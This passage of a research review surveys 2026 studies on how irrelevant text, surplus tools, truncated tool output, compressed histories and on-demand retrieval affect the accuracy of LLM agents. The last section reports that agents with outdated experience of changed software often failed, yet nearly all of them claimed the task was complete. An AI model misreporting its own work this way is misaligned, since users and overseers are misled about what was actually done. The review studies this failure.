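The gap between the two groups is too large to be an accident of grading, but the ranking within the top group means little. GPT-4o graded its own answers along with its competitors', no person checked the grades, and Oka did no significance tests. The task also has no answer key, because without a map in the prompt nobody can verify that a route is the best one.

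The task is also much easier than the one Dennett gave his robots, which had to find one important fact among thousands without being told to look for it. Oka gives the model ten facts and asks which of them matter. Ten is few enough that even R2D1, the robot that was still sorting implications when the bomb exploded, could have checked them all in time. The scores show that good models from early 2025 could sort a short list sensibly, but not that they could find what matters in a large store of facts.

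### Adding text that doesn't help

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested whether models can ignore useless text. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, takes questions from 11 existing datasets, which cover answering from documents, reasoning, alignment and the use of tools. Each question appears in four conditions: by itself, with a random document, with a random chat history, or with a misleading passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. These are the average scores:

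| Model | Question alone | Random document | Random chat | Misleading passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
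| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to a model's worst results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary average falls less steeply, from 80.2 to 57.0.

How much misleading passages lower a model's score depends on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 on a mathematics competition, but from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that require combining facts from several documents, and from 74.8 to 25.2 on simulated customer service for a shop. A competition problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the model doesn't need the passages. When the answer has to come from documents, the model can mistake a misleading passage for evidence.

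Lee and colleagues also gave models tools such as a search function and a calculator. This raised scores when there was no useless text and lowered them in the other three conditions. They suggest that the agents relied on whatever the tools returned and carried early mistakes into later steps. With misleading passages, prompting alone raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, only from 24.6 to 25.0. Training that rewarded the model for picking out the helpful information raised the score to 33.4.

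### Adding tools that the task doesn't need

The NoisyBench models all date from 2025. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a newer model and tests a different kind of distraction. Agents must complete 47 tasks in simulated applications for chatting, shopping, booking flights and so on. Together, the definitions of the more than 300 tools take up about 30,000 tokens.

Li and colleagues varied the number of irrelevant tools from none to the full set. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 completed far fewer tasks as the number grew, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 were largely unaffected. So it may no longer be necessary to hide a few hundred irrelevant tools from stronger models. This doesn't show that those models can ignore misleading passages, because a weather tool doesn't look like it could answer a question about the stock market.

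Models still have trouble with larger collections of tools. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports results on *ToolBench*, a set of tools that researchers use for testing. A model that received every tool's definition chose the right tool 92.4% of the time when there were 15 tools and 78.2% of the time when there were 640. With 752 or more of Alibaba Cloud's tools, the definitions no longer fitted into the context window. When a search program gave the model only a short list of tools, accuracy stayed stable as the collection grew.

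It can be misleading to judge such a program by how reliably its list includes something relevant, as designers often do. Suppose 4 of an agent's 58 tools are relevant to a request. A program that picked 29 tools at random would include at least one of the four about 94% of the time, and one that listed all 58 would always do so. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that when models received 100 items instead of 10, the list almost always contained something relevant, but accuracy fell by 10 to 16 percentage points.

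### Cutting results at a fixed length

Useless text can do harm, but so can a careless way of removing it. Suppose a tool reports on the house in JSON, a common format for structured data:

```
{"objects": ["book-1", "book-2", ..., "book-40", "cup"],
 "locked_rooms": ["kitchen"]}
```

If the harness keeps only the first 300 characters, it always deletes the list of locked rooms, because the books use up the space. In a house with three books, the list would fit. The number of books therefore determines whether the model receives the information about the locked door, regardless of whether the door matters.

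Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, found a fault in their own harness for an agent that diagnoses computer problems from detailed records of what the Linux operating system did. Over 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results at a fixed length, although even the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the context window. Among the cut results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls, while another list further along in the same results reached it in 4.7%.

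The agent's success followed the same pattern. It named the cause in 40 to 55 of 60 runs when a fault started a new process, which put the evidence in the early list. When the fault was in a program that was already running, the evidence was only in the late list, and the agent succeeded in 0 to 24 of 60 runs. But the second kind of fault may be harder to diagnose even from complete records, so this doesn't prove that the cut caused the failures.

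Sehgal and colleagues therefore repaired the harness, then put the cut back while keeping the model, tools and tasks the same. They used faults that start a new process. In one condition they also reversed the order of the fields, so that the cut deleted the list containing the culprit:

| Harness | Correct diagnoses | Tool calls | Computations | Findings per computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
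| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 18 | 0.61 |
| With the cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 32 | 0.34 |
| With the cut and reversed fields | 15 of 15 | 76 | 36 | 0.31 |

The last three columns are medians. The cut made the agent do more work but did not reduce the number of correct answers. Sehgal and colleagues had predicted that reversing the fields would lower accuracy, but it did not. The faulty process was the busiest one in the records, so it appeared in the first rows of every sorted table the agent made, and the cut left those rows in place.

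An agent has no such second route when a fault shows up in only one place. Sehgal and colleagues tested one such fault, from a real system in which the cut deleted all 128 relevant records. The agent found the cause in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in none of 5 with the cut. If the cut made no difference and three of the 11 runs succeeded, all three would fall in the repaired group about 12% of the time. Whether the cut explains the large difference in the original 720 runs is still unknown.

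Other harnesses cut text in similar ways. Sehgal and colleagues examined seven agent frameworks. One keeps only the first 500 characters of tool output, and another deletes the middle of any text longer than 20,000 characters.

### Shortening the history of a long task

A harness can also shorten the record of what the agent has already done. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) compared a full history with a compressed one on three kinds of artificial task, such as updating several account balances and reporting one at the end. In the compressed version, the model received only a running record of the state and its most recent messages.

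The odds of success fell as the number of steps grew, and they fell faster with the compressed history. Mittal found that each doubling of the number of steps changed the logarithm of the odds by −0.44 with the full history and −0.69 with the compressed one, which multiplied the odds by about 0.64 and 0.50 respectively. At these rates, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on a 4-step task (odds of 4 to 1) would have about a 52% chance of completing 32 steps with the full history and a 34% chance with the compressed one.

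Mittal concludes that long tasks fail because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two, because compressing the history shortened it but may also have removed something the model needed. Most of the nine models were old by the time of the study, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so their success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The result still shows that a shorter history can be worse than a long one when every step depends on those before it.

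In long web searches, by contrast, an agent did better with a shorter history. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of shortening the history on questions that can take dozens of searches. Qwen3.5, a large open model, answered 54.4% of the questions correctly with its full history, 60.1% when the software running it deleted all but the latest tool results, and 64.9% when it could hand parts of the search to sub-agents that returned only summaries.

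With the full history, the models often stopped searching or gave a doubtful answer long before they filled the context window. On one set of questions, Qwen3.5 did this without reaching a correct answer in 53.4% of its attempts. Telling it to keep searching lowered the figure only to 53.0%. Using sub-agents lowered it to 6.4% and raised the average number of tool calls from 22 to 57. Xia and colleagues found that models were more likely to stop early when the context contained many unsuccessful searches. Removing those searches from the context led the agent to search for longer, so part of the improvement comes from extra work.

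For coding agents, the main benefit of shortening the history is that they don't run out of space. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, compared four ways of doing it with a harness that simply stopped when the window was full. These are averages over four models on 500 real software problems:

| Context window | Runs that overflowed without shortening | Gain in success from shortening |
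| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 tokens | 78.7% | 35.7 points |
| 128,000 tokens | 8.7% | 2.7 points |

With windows of 64,000 and 96,000 tokens, the gains were 15.9 and 5.5 points. If the agents had mainly suffered from distraction, shortening should have helped more in the larger windows, where more old text could pile up.

### Fetching information when the agent needs it

A harness can let the model request what it needs during a task instead of choosing everything beforehand. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes several coding agents that do this for tools. Claude Code, for example, starts with only some of its 43 tools in the context and finds the rest through a search tool.

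Li and colleagues compared this method with loading every tool and with an automatic selection that a search program made before the task began:

| Tools in the context | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| 30 selected beforehand | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| 60 selected beforehand | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| Fetched on demand | 36.9% | 25.5% |

The search program looked for tools whose descriptions resembled the request. To send a message in the simulated chat application, an agent may also have to speed up the network connection, look up the recipient's ID and unblock a contact, none of which appear in the request. An agent that can search as it works may discover these steps when something fails, but only if it thinks to search. The robot that searched its memory for "cup" and "kitchen" missed the mopping schedule for the same reason, and language models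 that prune PDDL files can make this mistake too.

The search program's bad selections lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by up to 42 points. A designer who knew exactly which tools each task required could do better than the search program. But compared with giving the model every tool, even a perfect selection would have done little more than shorten the prompt, because the model performed about as well with hundreds of irrelevant tools as without them.

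In Anthropic's internal tests, by contrast, a tool for finding other tools raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Claude Opus 4 lost 16 points in *ComplexMCP*. The results most likely differ because *ComplexMCP* deliberately uses tools that depend on each other in ways their descriptions don't reveal, though the quality of the search may matter as well. Anthropic recommends searching for tools when their definitions take up more than 10,000 tokens and the gain is worth the delay of an extra step.

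For documents, the best method depends on how much there is to read. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?*, had agents answer questions about novels. In one condition the agent could search the raw text however it liked. In another it also had an index, prepared in advance, with a short description of each chapter or passage. These are the scores of OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-5.4 mini, on open questions in English:

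| Number of books | Raw text only | With an index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

With one book the index made no real difference, because the agent searched the text for the names in each question and read the passages around them. With 20 books the agent often couldn't find the right one without help. When an index put every passage's description into the context from the start, the agent scored only 0.27 on 20 books, hardly better than with no index. A conventional retriever selects passages before the model starts. In tests by He and colleagues on single books, with a different agent, this usually did worse than letting the agent read for itself. On questions in Chinese about 20 books, Codex scored below 0.1 with or without an index.

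An agent can fail to fetch information even if it knows where to look. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) had agents answer 158 questions with a chemistry simulator. The harness either put the simulator's report into the context or saved it as a file and gave the agent a table of contents. GPT-5.1's accuracy was 11.3 points lower with the file than with the report in context, and GPT-5.2's was 7.9 points lower, while GPT-5.4 and two Claude models lost almost no accuracy overall.

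The weaker results came from agents that never opened the report. They had also asked the simulator to write a few values to a separate file, and they answered from that. In one case the report gave a pH of 2.751, while the separate file gave 2.75065. The agent dropped the last digits instead of rounding, and chose the wrong option, 2.750. Telling agents to round correctly didn't help, but telling them to answer from the report brought GPT-5.2 back to about its original accuracy.

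### Why the studies disagree

The studies added and removed very different things. Tools for unrelated jobs are easy to ignore, and recent models do ignore them. A misleading passage resembles the evidence the model is looking for, and a record of failed searches is somewhat relevant because it shows what the agent has tried. Removing any of these can help, but Mittal's compression and Sehgal and colleagues' cut shortened text that contained the substance of the task. Token counts don't distinguish these cases, so "more context" and "less context" are poor descriptions of what the experiments changed.

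The length of the task matters because a harness has to shorten the history before anyone knows what later steps will require. Suppose the robot has looked into 100 cupboards and recorded whether each is empty, so that there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible records. If two different records had the same summary, the model would give the same answer about a cupboard that is empty in only one of them, and one of those answers would be wrong. A summary that allows a correct answer about every cupboard therefore needs at least 100 bits. If the user has already asked about a particular cupboard, one bit is enough to record whether it is empty.

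Tirmazi and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any set of possible questions and any permitted rate of error, the shortest adequate summary is as long as the shortest message that would let its recipient answer a question they learn only after receiving it. They also tested Anthropic's service for summarising an agent's history. They gave it 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was among them. Its answers to those questions were little better than guesses, while a standard data structure of the same size as the summary made far fewer errors.

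*Realize What Matters* (2026) describes a related difficulty: a passage can seem irrelevant until the agent has read something else. Its method therefore goes through the documents in rounds, and what it finds in one round can change what it keeps from a document in the next. This is a small-scale example of Fodor's point about botany and astronomy. The method only works if the documents are still available in later rounds.

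Deleting text is much less harmful if the agent can get it back. An agent that searches the web can open a page again, and a coding agent can reread a file. This may be why Fan and colleagues found no benefit in a tool for recalling deleted results. The agents rarely used it, and success was on average 0.36 points lower with it. In Mittal's tasks, by contrast, the agent could not recover a balance that was missing from the compressed record.

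Even then, the agent must have a reason to look. Li and colleagues often saw agents add an item to a shopping cart and pay without first checking whether the cart was empty, although they could have checked with a single call. The agents acted as if anything they hadn't seen wasn't there, much as a planner does under the closed-world assumption.

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured a similar failure in *Experience Rot*. Their agents completed a task with a calendar, a task list or a mail program, then did another task of the same kind. Between the tasks, the researchers sometimes changed one detail of the software without announcing it. For example, they renamed the calendar's participant field from "attendees" to "guests", and the program silently ignored the old name.

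In tests where the documentation didn't explain what a number meant (such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest), agents succeeded 63% of the time without earlier experience, always when their experience was still valid, and 23% of the time when it was out of date. Even when the context included a tool definition that listed the new field or value, agents with outdated experience failed in about half of the runs. They had assumed, in line with the common-sense law of inertia, that whatever nobody had mentioned was still the same. Nearly all of them reported that they had completed the task. Announcing the update barely helped. Having the agent check the result after each change did help, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model.
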